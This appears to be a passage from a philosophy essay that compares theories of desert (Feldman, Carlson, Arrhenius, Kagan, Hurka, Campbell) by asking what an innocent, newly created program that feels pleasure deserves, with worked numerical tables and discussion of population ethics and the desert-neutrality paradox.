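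Arrhenius raises a different objection, using the example of one person who deserves 2 units and has 1, and another who deserves 100 and has 99. On Carlson's formula, giving either of them one more unit raises the total value by one. Arrhenius thinks the first person has the stronger claim, since she has only half of what she deserves. The objection is persuasive where people deserve something, but it doesn't help us decide how to treat the program, because the program deserves zero and its 100 units can't be expressed as a multiple of zero.

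Carlson's formula originates in the idea of fit, but under it a single being's best outcome is never to receive exactly what it deserves. Additional pleasure starts to matter less above the deserved amount. A program that deserves 50 units of pain and receives them has a life worth −50. If it receives 100 units of pleasure instead, its life improves to about −38.

*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* proposes a similar curve for people with neutral or positive desert, but adds a ceiling. As a deserving person gets more than she deserves, the value of her life keeps rising toward a maximum that it never reaches. The paper treats the well-being of someone with neutral desert like this surplus, so an innocent being's enjoyment is good, although each addition counts for less. For example, the value of *p* units might be 100*p* divided by (*p* + 100). The program's 100 units would then be worth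 50, and a million units would be worth just under 100. With k at 0.5, Carlson's formula values a million units at 1,000 and sets no upper limit. The ceiling would therefore limit the claims of super-beneficiaries far more than Carlson's formula does.

One objection to this proposal is that if desert is a matter of what is fitting, value should presumably be highest when someone gets exactly what she deserves. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* replies that the theory only needs something special to happen at that point, and that the value of further well-being does begin to diminish much more sharply there. This reply preserves the conviction that an innocent creature's joy is good, but it weakens the idea of fit, since more pleasure than someone deserves can be better than exactly the right amount.

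### Adding a value for fit

In Arrhenius's theory, the value of a life is the amount of pleasure in it plus its desert value, which depends on how closely that pleasure matches what the person deserves. The value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives.

Desert value follows two principles. First, it is higher when what someone receives better fits what they deserve. Arrhenius considers several ways to make this precise and settles on a symmetrical one. If two people deserve the same amount, only the distance between what they deserve and what they receive matters, not whether they receive too much or too little. Second, a given improvement in fit adds more desert value when the mismatch is larger. For someone who deserves 10 units, going from 3 to 4 adds more than going from 4 to 5.

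Arrhenius doesn't supply a formula, but −0.01(*p* − *d*)² is a simple illustration that satisfies both of his principles. Many other formulas would too. For a program that deserves zero, the illustrative formula gives these results.

| Pleasure received | Desert value | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −6.25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | −25 | 25 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 200 | −400 | −200 |

Up to 50 units, each addition to the program's bliss does more good as pleasure than harm as misfit. Beyond 50, each addition does more harm than good. At 100 units the bliss adds nothing overall to the value of the world, and at 200 it would have been much better not to start the program.

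Even on this formula, it is best for someone to get 50 units more pleasure than she deserves. If she deserves 100 units, her life is worth 100 if she gets 100, and 125 if she gets 150. The desert value alone is highest when she gets exactly what she deserves, so on a theory that also counts pleasure as good, some surplus will usually be better.

Both principles can hold even if more bliss never makes the world worse. Suppose each surplus unit of pleasure adds slightly more loss from misfit than the one before, but always less than half a unit. This satisfies both principles, yet each additional unit of the program's pleasure still adds more than half a unit to the total. A critic who says that an innocent being's bliss can be bad overall therefore needs both the idea of fit and a claim about how heavily misfit weighs against pleasure.

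Under symmetry, if an innocent program deserves zero, 100 units of pleasure and 100 units of pain have the same desert value, since both miss by 100. This is uncomfortable because it makes unearned bliss as bad a departure from desert as unearned agony. Arrhenius would reply that the two lives still differ greatly in total value, 0 and −200 on the illustrative formula, because one contains pleasure and the other pain. He defends symmetry this way for someone who deserves 3 units, arguing that getting 4 is better than getting 2 but that the extra pleasure is enough to explain why.

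The explanation works less well in extreme cases. Most people would think that torturing an innocent being wrongs it in a way that delighting it does not, and that this is partly because of what it deserves. Arrhenius allows that people with such intuitions should prefer a weaker version of his first principle, which does not require symmetry. A defender of that version could make the penalty for surplus very small and keep a heavy one for undeserved pain, but would still have to apply some penalty to the program's bliss, because even under the weaker version the desert value falls as the surplus grows.

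The main argument for accepting this drawback concerns distribution. Suppose that one innocent program has 100 units of pleasure and another has 100 units of pain, and that a transfer would leave the first with 90 units of pleasure and the second with 90 units of pain. On a multiplier view the two outcomes tie, because the pleasure and pain cancel out in both. Arrhenius's theory favours the transfer because it brings both programs closer to zero. Under the illustrative formula, the total rises from −200 to −162.

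His second principle also favours equality among beings that deserve the same. Suppose two innocent programs have 60 and 40 units of pleasure, and an engineer moves 10 from the first to the second. The penalty on the richer program falls from 36 to 25, while the penalty on the poorer one rises from 16 to 25. The combined penalty falls by 2, so the total rises from 48 to 50. Arrhenius proves that an equal division is best for any number of people with the same desert level. His theory therefore meets both of Carlson's requirements, unlike the multiplier view.

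These advantages are real, but they give little reason to discount the bliss of a program that exists alone. In each case, discounting pleasure beyond what someone deserves explains why it would be better for someone else to have some of it. That justification doesn't apply when nobody else could have the pleasure, yet the theory still discounts it. A theory that explained the same preferences by priority for the worse off, or by the badness of inequality, would not have to imply that an innocent being can have more pleasure than it deserves.

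### Kagan's mountains

Kagan reaches a similar shape by thinking about individuals. He draws a separate graph for each person, with the person's well-being on the horizontal axis and how good the situation is from the standpoint of desert on the vertical. The line rises to a peak at the amount of well-being the person deserves and falls on both sides. A more virtuous person's peak is further to the right.

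Kagan's argument for a peak, which uses the case of Dorian, does not transfer easily to happiness. When we say that Dorian has suffered enough, we are protecting him from further harm, but a limit on the program's happiness would protect nobody. Kagan suggests that the right side of a very virtuous person's mountain might level off, but he doesn't say whether an innocent being's might too. He adds that some moderates would not only deny that anyone deserves to suffer but also erase the mountain with its peak at zero. For them, no program could have neutral desert in the sense used here, because every being would deserve at least some happiness.

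The two sides of a mountain need not be equally steep. If we must leave either a saint or a sinner 10 units short of what they deserve, Kagan thinks it is clearly better to shortchange the sinner, so the left side of the saint's mountain must be steeper. If one of them must instead receive 10 units too many, it is better to give the surplus to the saint, so the right side of her mountain must be gentler. As a person's virtue increases, the whole mountain swings to the right like a bell, which Kagan calls bell motion.

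Bell motion implies that surplus pleasure is worse in the program, which is innocent, than in a saint, but less bad than in a vicious being. For illustration, each surplus unit might reduce value from the standpoint of desert by 0.2 if a saint has it, 0.5 if the program has it, and 0.8 if a vicious being has it. Kagan derives bell motion from the idea that fault forfeits first, but fault can explain only part of this ranking. The program is no more at fault than the saint, so the difference between them has to depend on the program's lack of virtue.

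Kagan draws his mountains with straight sides for simplicity, although he finds it more plausible that they get steeper further from the peak. This steepening, which is the same idea as Arrhenius's second principle, makes very large surpluses disproportionately worse than small ones.

Kagan counts the value of pleasure itself separately from the value of desert, so more pleasure can improve the world even where the line on one of these graphs falls. Suppose the program's slope is a constant 0.5, and desert and pleasure carry equal weight. Each surplus unit of pleasure then adds one unit of value and removes half a unit of desert value, so more pleasure for the program always improves the world, at half the usual rate. If the line gets steeper as pleasure increases, the losses might eventually exceed the gains.

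### How much a perfect fit is worth

Kagan also asks how high the mountains should be. A peak's height represents how much good it does, from the standpoint of desert, when someone gets exactly what they deserve. He calls the line connecting all the peaks the skyline and compares three versions of it.

On the standard skyline, every peak is equally high, so the same amount of good results whoever gets what she deserves. On the sea-level skyline, every peak only reaches the horizontal axis, because getting what one deserves avoids something bad but does no good beyond that. On the V-shaped skyline, the peaks are higher for people who deserve great happiness or suffering and lowest for people who deserve neither. Kagan does not choose among the three skylines in his lecture.

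The choice matters for a program that deserves zero. Suppose the standard skyline has a height of 20 and each surplus unit subtracts 0.5. The results below count only value from the standpoint of desert.

| Skyline | Program receives nothing | Program receives 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | −30 |
| Sea-level | 0 | −50 |
| V-shaped | 0 | −50 |

The standard skyline strangely implies that running a program that deserves nothing and feels nothing would add 20 to the value of the world, because the program would get exactly what it deserves. An engineer could then make the world far better by running a billion such programs. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* seems right to hold that it is neither good nor bad for someone who deserves nothing to get nothing. The paper also objects that, on Kagan's graphs, it is no better for a person who deserves 30 units to get 30 than for a person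 who deserves 10 to get 10.

The V-shaped skyline avoids both problems, but in the table it does not reduce the penalty for the program's bliss. It seems to capture the idea that it matters less whether morally neutral beings get exactly what they deserve, which would be a reason not to worry about the program's surplus. But the skyline shows only how much good a perfect fit does. The sides of the mountain determine how much is lost by missing it, so someone who thinks fit hardly matters for morally neutral beings should make the sides of those beings' mountains nearly flat, whatever the height of the peak.

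The left arm of the V is also controversial because it implies that a great villain's suffering does a great deal of good when he suffers exactly as much as he deserves. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* describes this implication as unappealing and places even the best outcome for a vicious person below zero. Part of this disagreement may arise because the vertical axis of the paper's graphs includes the contribution of well-being itself, which Kagan's leaves out.

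Kagan mentions another way to draw the V, with its lowest point at the amount deserved by someone neither virtuous nor vicious. He expects moderates, and many retributivists, to place this amount above zero. If they are right, an innocent being's first units of pleasure would not be surplus. A new program may not share that starting point, since Kagan is thinking of people who have had the opportunity to be good or bad.

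### Hurka's curve for a neutral person

In *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, Hurka treats desert as a value that attaches to combinations. When a virtuous person enjoys pleasure, her virtue and her pleasure are each good, and their occurrence in the same life is a further good, which he calls a desert-good. When a vicious person enjoys pleasure, the combination is a desert-evil.

Hurka's curves have peaks like Kagan's. If one person is twice as virtuous as another, her ideal amount of pleasure is twice as great, and her having it has twice as much desert-value. He thinks it would plainly be better to give a saint her ideal reward than to give a slightly virtuous person his. This rule and the corresponding one for the vicious together produce a V-shaped skyline. The curves for virtuous and vicious people are below zero at the point of neither pleasure nor pain, because the absence of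 a deserved reward or punishment is bad in itself.

For a person with no virtue and no vice, the ideal amount is zero. On Hurka's graph, the depth of this person's curve directly beneath any peak is always greater than the height of that peak. He uses this to explain the common view about criminal law that punishing an innocent person is a greater evil than failing to inflict the same punishment on someone who deserves it.

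Hurka applies the comparison only to punishment, but he says that it holds for any peak, and for virtuous people the peak is an amount of pleasure. Suppose that 100 units of pleasure are ideal for a saint, and that her having them is a desert-good of 20. The same 100 units in the program would then be a desert-evil larger than the saint's desert-good, perhaps 30. Since Hurka also counts pleasure as good in itself, the program's pleasure could still be worth 70 overall.

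Extending the comparison this far is doubtful. Many people accept that it is better to let several guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person, but hardly anyone believes that it is better to leave several good people unrewarded than to let one morally neutral person enjoy an unearned holiday. The argument from punishment supports a steep curve for the innocent when they receive pain, but it does not support any particular curve when they receive pleasure, as in the program's case.

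Hurka also notes that theories of moral desert usually apply to whole lives: people deserve a certain total of happiness because of their virtue or vice over a lifetime. On such a theory, we could not tell in the program's first second whether its 100 units were surplus. If it lived for years and became kind, the early bliss might turn out to be part of what it deserved. This could not happen if the program stopped as soon as the pleasure ended.

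### One value or two

Skarsaune divides these theories into two groups. Feldman, Carlson, Arneson and Skow treat desert as a modifier, which changes how much someone's pleasure contributes to the value of the world. Kagan, Hurka and Arrhenius treat fit as a separate value and add it to whatever value the pleasure has. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* mostly fits the first group, but its two authors disagree about why surplus pleasure remains good. One thinks desert-adjusted well-being explains all of its value, while the other thinks well-being also contributes some value independently of desert.

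Arrhenius shows that the difference need not affect the numbers. We can take the value a modifier theory gives a life, subtract the life's pleasure, and treat the remainder as the contribution of desert. Feldman's −49 becomes 1 for the pleasure and −50 for the misfit. On Carlson's formula with k at 0.5, the program's 10 becomes 100 for its pleasure and −90 for having more than it deserves. Arrhenius therefore thinks it matters more which formula best matches our judgments than how many bearers of value there are.

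Hurka argues that a deserved punishment calls for mixed feelings, which is one reason to prefer separate values. By the same reasoning, we should be glad that the program feels pleasure and sorry that it has more than it deserves. As with the punishment, a defender of Feldman can explain the gladness by what is good for the program. Arrhenius also suggests a bolder reply. If the value of a pleasure depends on what the recipient deserves, then the pleasure considered alone has no settled value, and we should have no attitude towards it until we know more. This is hard to accept, because someone who learned only that a creature somewhere was feeling delight would ordinarily be glad without waiting to hear about its character.

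The proposed regret is more troubling than the gladness, because few people feel any regret when a baby laughs for longer than it has earned. If regret would be out of place, then either the baby deserves its pleasure or getting more than one deserves is not always a misfit. This objection applies to the discount itself, so it holds whether we count one value or two.

How desert relates to other values matters more if desert is the source of them all. Malcai and Segev contrast the common pluralist view, on which desert, equality, priority for the worse off and utility are distinct concerns, with a monistic view on which desert is basic and the others derive from it. A pluralist can say that the program's bliss is bad in terms of desert but good in terms of utility, and then weigh the two. A monist has no independent value of pleasure to weigh against desert. If the program deserves nothing,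 she has to find some other connection with desert to explain why its pleasure is good at all. She faces the same difficulty with babies if, as Malcai and Segev presume, desert does not apply to them.

The choice between a modifier and an added value does matter if the program has no desert level. Carlson's formula needs a number for *d*, and without one the value of the program's pleasure is undefined. On Arrhenius's theory, it is natural to say that the pleasure has nothing to fit, so there is no desert value to add and the pleasure keeps its own value. On the illustrative formula, the program's 100 units are then worth 100 if it has no desert level and 0 if it deserves exactly zero.

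## What a newly created being deserves

On a fit view, we cannot put a value on the innocent program's 100 units of pleasure until we know its default desert, which is what it deserves in its first moment. Philosophers have seldom discussed default desert at length, because the people in their examples already have histories, but their theories differ on it. Some imply that a new being deserves exactly zero, and others that desert doesn't apply to it at all. Feldman held that every person starts out deserving a good deal of pleasure. The starting level may also depend on the being's moral status.

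### A default of zero

Anyone who thinks that desert depends only on conduct or character will naturally put a new program's desert at zero, because the program has done nothing to raise or lower it. Hurka makes the ideal amount of pleasure proportional to virtue, so the ideal amount is zero when virtue is zero.

This reasoning works best for someone we can assess, such as an adult who has had many chances to help or harm people and whose kindnesses and cruelties roughly cancel out. The program has no moral record at all. It seems more like a cricketer who has never batted, and so has no batting average, than one who is always out without scoring and averages zero. To show that the program deserves zero, someone would have to explain why an empty record counts as a balanced one.

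A program with a default of zero also has less protection under Feldman's theory than his six principles suggest. The principle that neutral desert leaves the value of pleasure unchanged fixed the program's bliss at exactly 100. Arrhenius (2003) reports in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* that Feldman later confirmed to him that the original principles about neutral desert were confused. A defender of the multiplier view can still hold the principle, but she can no longer rely on Feldman's authority for it.

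### No desert level

Ross thought that questions of desert don't arise for animals. In *The Right and the Good*, he held that an animal's pleasure is always good in itself and its pain always bad. A moral being's pleasure may be undeserved or express a vicious disposition, and either fact can outweigh the pleasure's goodness. Neither can be true of a dog enjoying its dinner, so the only relevant fact is that a sentient being feels pleasure, which is good.

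Malcai and Segev treat babies similarly, presuming that desert does not apply to them. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* is less clear. It allows only morally responsible beings to have positive or negative desert, which could mean that all other beings deserve zero or that they have no desert level. But it describes well-being as good for "somebody or something with neutral desert", and "something" suggests that it places at least some creatures that aren't persons at zero.

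Pain is a problem for the idea that innocent creatures have no desert level. When a baby falls seriously ill, people say that no child deserves this. If desert doesn't apply to babies, the remark is true only because babies can't deserve anything, good or bad. People seem to mean something stronger, that the illness conflicts with what the baby deserves. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a baby's laughter conflicts with what the baby deserves. People therefore seem to apply desert to a baby's pain but not to its pleasure.

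We could accommodate this by treating desert as a minimum. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, describes a version of the fit view on which it is bad to fall short of the deserved level but not bad to exceed it. He illustrates this with need. Someone might think that once everyone has what they need, justice does not constrain who gets the rest. If the program deserves at least zero in this sense, 100 units of pain would be worse than their amount alone implies, because they put the program below what it deserves, while 100 units of pleasure would keep their full value.

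The drawback of setting a minimum is that desert no longer favours sharing surplus pleasure. If two innocent programs have 60 and 40 units, Arrhenius's symmetrical version of fit favours moving 10 units from the first to the second. With a minimum, both programs already have at least what they deserve, so the transfer makes no difference to fit. An argument for equality between them would have to rest on something other than desert.

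### Feldman's hundred units

Feldman (1995), in *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proposed that each person starts off deserving 100 units, where one unit represents a life barely worth living. He connected this proposal with two moral doctrines. The first is a form of egalitarianism on which all people deserve the same until they do evil, suffer harm or receive more than their fair share. The second is that merely being a person gives someone a certain worth, which Feldman interpreted as deserving some positive amount of good.

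His claim covers only people. To keep his puzzle simple, he assumed that nobody else receives value. He added that a fuller account would drop this assumption because dogs, cats and ponies may also receive it, but he didn't say what these animals deserve. His wording also shifts between "being a person" and "being human". The difference doesn't affect his examples, but it matters for a program, which might be a person but cannot be human.

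If the program is a person, then on Feldman's theory it deserves 100 units of pleasure and receives 100, even though it did nothing to earn them. Feldman values such a life at 200, twice what a plain hedonist would.

On Feldman's theory, people also use up their desert by enjoying what they deserve. He illustrated this with a simplified game in which players give one another pleasure or pain. Everyone begins with a desert level of 100. If one player gives *n* units of pleasure to another whose desert is positive, the recipient's desert falls by *n*, the giver's rises by half of *n*, and the value of the world rises by twice *n*. Under these rules, an engineer who gave a new program 100 units of pleasure would add 200 to the value of the world, reduce the program's desert to zero, and raise her own desert by 50.

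The game has no official rule for a recipient whose desert is zero, but Feldman suggested that *n* units might then be worth half of *n*, so a second 100 units would add 50. He allowed that this might push the recipient's desert below zero. Under the rules, any further pleasure would then subtract half its amount from the total value. An innocent program could acquire the desert level of a wrongdoer by enjoying itself for too long. This is hard to accept, and it conflicts with another passage in the essay, where pleasure beyond the deserved amount adds less and less value but never subtracts any. The game was a simplified model, so that passage is probably a better guide to Feldman's view.

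Feldman's argument for a positive default needs a further reason why having moral standing means deserving a particular amount of pleasure. We can agree that a person's interests count as much as anyone else's, and that she has moral standing in this sense, without thinking that she deserves any such amount. Someone who ignores her pain because she has done nothing impressive makes a moral mistake, but a plain hedonist, who doesn't believe in desert, can explain that mistake just as well as Feldman can.

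It is also unclear how much a newly created being deserves. According to Arrhenius, Feldman called his numerical representation "somewhat arbitrary". In *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, Arrhenius writes that, as far as he knows, nobody who adjusts value for merit has shown how to get from a ranking of people by merit to the amount of welfare each person merits. Even if every person has great worth, we don't know whether each therefore merits 20, 100 or 1,000 units of welfare.

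*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* mentions a different basis for a positive default without endorsing it. Perhaps persons who are not defective begin life connected to values such as empathy and kindness, through their genes or their surroundings. It would then be fitting for them to receive some well-being, at least until they disconnect themselves from those values. On this account, a program that is a person but has no trace of kindness would not start with positive desert.

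### A level set by moral status

A default could also vary between kinds of being. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees and that a person's well-being counts for more than the same amount of well-being in an animal with simpler mental capacities. We could extend the idea to desert by letting status determine how much well-being an individual deserves, as well as how much that well-being counts. A person might start at 100 units, a program with the mind of a clever animal at 20, and one with the mind of an insect close to zero.

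*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* also holds that personhood comes in degrees, but applies the idea to how much it matters whether a being gets what it deserves. It suggests that this matters more for highly autonomous people, because they are more firmly attached to their values. A being with little autonomy might therefore deserve as much as anyone, but giving it too much or too little would be only a small loss.

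A default based on status avoids a sharp line between persons, who would deserve 100 units, and all other sentient beings, about which Feldman says nothing. But it has the same problem with amounts, and a new one. If the amount depends on how much pleasure a being can feel, a super-beneficiary deserves enormous pleasure because it can enjoy it, and its pleasure would hardly ever be surplus. If the amount depends on intelligence or autonomy instead, a simple program built for intense pleasure would have a large surplus as soon as it ran, even though it would be less able than anyone to do wrong.

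### The program's bliss under each default

The table gives the value of the program's 100 units of pleasure on three of the theories already described. For the multiplier view, we assume the multiplier starts at 1 and rises by 0.005 for each deserved unit, so a being that deserves 100 units has the same multiplier of 1.5 that we gave the saint. Carlson's formula uses an exponent of 0.5 for surplus pleasure. The last column subtracts the illustrative penalty for misfit from the value of the pleasure. That penalty is one hundredth of the squared gap between pleasure and desert.

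| Default desert | Multiplier view | Carlson's formula | Pleasure plus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 110 | about 29 | 36 |
| 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| No desert level | 100 | no result | 100 |

In ordinary speech, deserving zero sounds the same as having no desert level, because in both cases there is no pleasure that the program deserves. The two differ on the fit views, because pleasure can fail to match a desert level only if there is one, even if that level is zero. Carlson's formula gives no result in the last row, but we could add a rule that pleasure keeps its ordinary value where desert doesn't apply. The program's bliss would then be worth 100, ten times its value if the program deserves zero.

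This difference has the awkward consequence that the program can make its own happiness worth much less to the world by becoming slightly good. Suppose it has no desert level until its first moral choice, a small kindness for which it deserves one unit of pleasure. Under Carlson's formula with the added rule, its 100 units of pleasure are worth 100 before the kindness and 1 plus the square root of 99, or about 11, afterwards.

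A defender could respond that kindness makes the program a different kind of being, to which stricter standards apply. That explains why its pleasure should be judged against its desert, but not why a kind and happy being should make the world so much worse. A high default avoids most of the drop, because a program that already deserves 100 units is not hurt by deserving one more. Treating desert as a minimum avoids the whole drop. Without one of these changes, anyone who combines a fit view with the claim that desert applies only to agents has to accept that the world can become much worse when a being becomes an agent.

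### Programs that feel and programs that choose

The right default for the program depends partly on whether it is an agent. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* gives a fairly demanding account of the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. On this account, an autonomous being can form a coherent set of beliefs and desires, including desires about which desires to have, and can act on its desires. It must also have formed this set without "alien influences", meaning influences from outside its normal thinking that would move it to revise its desires if it knew about them.

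A program could feel pleasure without meeting any of these conditions. It might have only a steady feeling of enjoyment, with no desires about its desires and no way to act. Such a program is closer to Ross's animals than to a neutral adult, and it is hard to see why zero would be the right amount of pleasure for it. It seems better to say that it has no desert level, or that it deserves at least zero. Like a baby, it has no moral record, but a baby will usually grow up to be morally responsible, and this program never will. So even if babies have a desert level because of what they will become, that gives us no reason to assign one to the program.

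A program that is an agent from its first moment is a stranger case, because humans never exist in that condition. A child becomes responsible gradually and has already done many things by the time she is fully responsible. The new program could understand reasons, reflect on its desires and choose between actions, but it would not yet have chosen anything. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* bases desert most fundamentally on the choices by which a person connects herself to certain values, so the program would have the capacity for desert before it had used it.

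Feldman's default applies more easily here, provided that "person" doesn't mean "human". If personhood alone earns no one anything, a new agent either has a desert level of zero or has no desert level at all. Unlike a baby, a new agent is something we could already hold responsible for what it does next. That responsibility doesn't give it a record that balances at zero, though it may make zero seem more appropriate.

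### Why Feldman wanted a high default

Feldman meant his default to help with a problem about population size. In the version of *Justice, desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion* in his collected papers, Feldman (1997) explains totalism as the view that the value of a world is the sum of the values its inhabitants receive. Combined with plain hedonism, totalism leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a very happy one.

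Suppose one world contains ten billion people with 100 units of pleasure each, and another contains a billion billion people with one unit each. The second world has a million times as much total pleasure, so the plain hedonist must call it far better. Ranking worlds by average pleasure would reverse the order, but *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* points out that it also has the strange implication that two people with 20 units each make a better world than millions of people with just under 20.

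A default desert level of 100 reverses the ranking without using averages. Everyone in the happy world gets what they deserve, so on Feldman's figures each life is worth 200 and the world is worth two trillion. In the crowded world each life is worth −49. The solution depends on the default being high. If people began with a desert level of zero, or with none, their one unit of pleasure would not be less than they deserve, and the crowded world would rank higher again.

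The same default answers a puzzle about a single, immensely happy being. Feldman imagines a god who can create only one person but can give that person slightly more than a billion billion units. Totalism combined with plain hedonism ranks this one-person world above the crowded one, which Feldman thinks preposterous. He replies that as someone receives more than she deserves, each further unit adds less value to the world, and the total may approach a maximum. He suggests that the one-person world might be worth about 1,000, depending on the exact curve, which is only five times the 200 he would assign to a person who deserves 100 units and gets them. So under the default, the program with 100 units is valued generously, while super-beneficiaries have little reason to ask for more.

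It is much less favorable to programs with mild pleasures. If an engineer starts a program that deserves 100 units of pleasure and gives it only one, the program enjoys itself and nobody suffers, but on Feldman's figures the world is worse by 49. Feldman considered the worry that someone ought to kill people who receive so little, to prevent this badness. He answered that such a person already exists, and that killing him would leave him with even less of what he deserves. This is a reason not to shut down a program that is already running, but it gives the engineer no reason to start one.

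An even less attractive consequence of the figures is that it would be better to start one program in agony than 21 that mildly enjoy themselves. Suppose that a program deserves 100 units of pleasure but receives 100 units of pain, and that its life is worth −1,000. Twenty-one programs that deserve the same amount but receive one unit of pleasure each are together worth −1,029. Whatever the exact numbers, enough mildly happy lives will be worse than any finite amount of agony, as long as each has a negative value that doesn't shrink as more are added.

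Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, offers four lines of argument for the repugnant conclusion and argues that opposition to it rests on an intuition open to several distorting influences. Anyone who agrees with him has much less reason to adopt a default of 100, because the main argument for setting it so high was that it helps avoid the repugnant conclusion. The remaining claim, about the worth of persons, doesn't settle how high the default should be.

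### Minds that deserve very little

Even if persons deserve a lot by default, a crowded world whose inhabitants deserve very little is still a problem for the theory. Feldman assigned a value of 2 to the life of someone who deserves one unit of pleasure and receives it. A billion billion such lives would be worth two billion billion, far more than the happy world's two trillion. Because these people get exactly what they deserve, the theory gives no grounds for lowering that total because they get too little.

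Feldman answered partly by accepting the result and partly by questioning how such a world could come about. Everyone starts at 100, so people can end up deserving one unit only if something has lowered their desert. In his game, each player could inflict 198 units of pain on somebody deserving, which lowers the attacker's desert by 99. This does enormous damage to the world. Feldman puts the loss at 5,960 for ten players, though the figure under his own rules is 3,960. Players could also each enjoy 99 deserved units before receiving the last one, but such people have lived very well, and Feldman is "delighted" that his theory ranks their world so highly.

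His rules support his conclusion about cruelty even more strongly than he noticed, because they also raise a victim's desert by the amount of pain she suffers. If each of the ten players attacks one player and is the victim of another, each loses 99 from attacking, gains 198 from being hurt, and ends up deserving 199 units. Mutual cruelty therefore leaves everyone with a stronger claim to compensation, so it cannot produce a world of people who all deserve next to nothing.

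Arrhenius rejected Feldman's theory as an account of the value of populations. He argued that it isn't clear whether the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion and that it has other counterintuitive implications. One of his remarks suggests how to strengthen the objection so that it doesn't require a population in which everyone deserves exactly what they get. Even if no single life had a neutral desert value, a group of lives could have one overall, because its members' positive and negative values would cancel out. A world made up of such groups would be worth its total pleasure, as on plain hedonism, so with enough members it would be better than any world of very happy people.

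Feldman's reply is weakest for beings that aren't persons. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* restates the objection with creatures that need not be persons and that deserve and receive a tiny amount of well-being. They have done nothing wrong and have not already enjoyed a long and happy life. If a being's status sets what it deserves by default, they start out deserving very little. Artificial minds make this version easy to picture, since an engineer could copy a simple program that deserves one unit as many times as her hardware allowed. On Feldman's figures, each copy would add 2 to the value of the world, and enough copies would be better than any given number of happy people.

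*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* considers three replies. The first is that the crowded world is better because it contains no injustice, which the paper finds implausible. The second is that friendship and similar goods in the happy world outrank any amount of simple pleasure. The paper rejects this partly because a crowded world might contain friendships too, along with enough misery to keep its lives barely worth living. The paper favors the third reply, that each additional life of the same kind adds less value to the world than the one before, so that there is a limit to how much value such lives can add in total.

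This last reply blocks the conclusion whatever the creatures deserve. But it would also block the original repugnant conclusion without giving anyone a default of 100, because a limit on what any number of barely happy lives can add already explains why the crowded world is worse. Feldman's high default therefore either leaves the problem unsolved for simple minds or has to be combined with a principle that could have solved it alone.

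### The desert-neutrality paradox

Theories of desert face a further problem when they compare worlds with different inhabitants. In *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox*, Campbell (2022) raises this problem for axiological retributivism, the view that deserved suffering can be good in itself. He adapts an argument that John Broome made about welfare. Many people feel that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. But if adding Alice at a low level of happiness is neutral, and adding her at a high level is also neutral, then the two outcomes seem equally good, even though the one where she is happier is plainly better.

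Campbell's example is Hitler, who we may suppose deserves a certain large amount of suffering. On a retributivist's graph, the value of Hitler's life in terms of desert peaks above zero at exactly that amount. As he suffers less, the value falls and eventually crosses zero. We can then compare the value, in terms of desert alone, of three worlds that are alike in every other respect that matters to desert. To keep them alike, Campbell assumes that the world without Hitler contains other evil deeds as bad as his.

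1. A world in which Hitler suffers less than he deserves, at the point where his graph crosses zero, is as good as a world without him.
2. A world in which he suffers exactly as much as he deserves is also as good as a world without him.
3. The two worlds that contain Hitler are therefore equally good.
4. But a retributivist must say that the world in which he gets exactly what he deserves is better.

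The second step needs defending, because the graph gives Hitler's fully deserved suffering a positive value. Campbell finds it very counterintuitive that the world would be better, even in one respect, because an additional evil person came into existence and suffered. Retributivists can say that such a person ought to suffer if he exists, but Campbell calls it "unpalatably sadistic" to say that he should exist so that he can suffer. They also cannot say that adding him makes things worse in terms of desert, since he gets exactly what he deserves.

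One response is that a neutral addition makes the world neither better nor worse, but not equally good either. Similarly, someone may think that neither Mozart nor Debussy was the better composer without thinking that they were exactly equal. This relation doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next, so step 3 no longer follows. Campbell argues that this response makes neutrality far too powerful. Suppose that Stalin gets exactly what he deserves in a world without Hitler. In a second world, Stalin suffers slightly too little, and Hitler exists and suffers exactly as he deserves. The second world has a flaw and a neutral addition, so it should be worse. But the response implies that it is neither better nor worse, as if adding Hitler had made up for Stalin's suffering too little.

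To see why, take a third world in which Stalin gets what he deserves and Hitler suffers only up to the point where his graph crosses zero. We can assume that Hitler's shortfall there matters more than Stalin's small one in the second world, so the third world is worse than the second. If the second were worse than the world without Hitler, the third would be too. But the third differs from the world without Hitler only by the supposedly neutral addition of Hitler.

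Retributivists could say instead that deserved suffering is good only on the condition that the evil person exists, and adds nothing to the case for his existing. Campbell finds this better motivated, but the same kind of example defeats it. On this view, the flawed world with both men should be exactly as good as a world with the same flaw and no Hitler. Yet the third world is better than the one without Hitler, since it treats Stalin properly and its version of Hitler is neutral, and the flawed world with both men is better still. If "better than" is transitive, the flawed world with both men is therefore better than the world it was supposed to equal. Retributivists must either deny transitivity, which Campbell finds hard to accept, or give up retributivism, which he thinks would be reasonable.

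### Innocent beings and surplus pleasure

Campbell's argument concerns only people who deserve to suffer, but we can apply it to the program. Suppose the program deserves zero, and compare three worlds: one without it, one where it has 50 units of pleasure, and one where it has 100. Many people would say that adding an innocent, happy being makes nothing worse in terms of desert. If so, both additions are neutral. But a fit view that penalises surplus ranks 50 units above 100 in terms of desert, because 50 is closer to zero, so we get the same contradiction.

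Unlike the retributivist, a defender of the fit view can deny that the additions are neutral, because on her view surplus pleasure is a misfit and makes the world worse in that respect. She can consistently hold this and still count the pleasure itself as good. But she must then say that an engineer who creates a harmless, happy being makes the world worse in terms of desert, which conflicts directly with the thought that innocent joy is unobjectionable.

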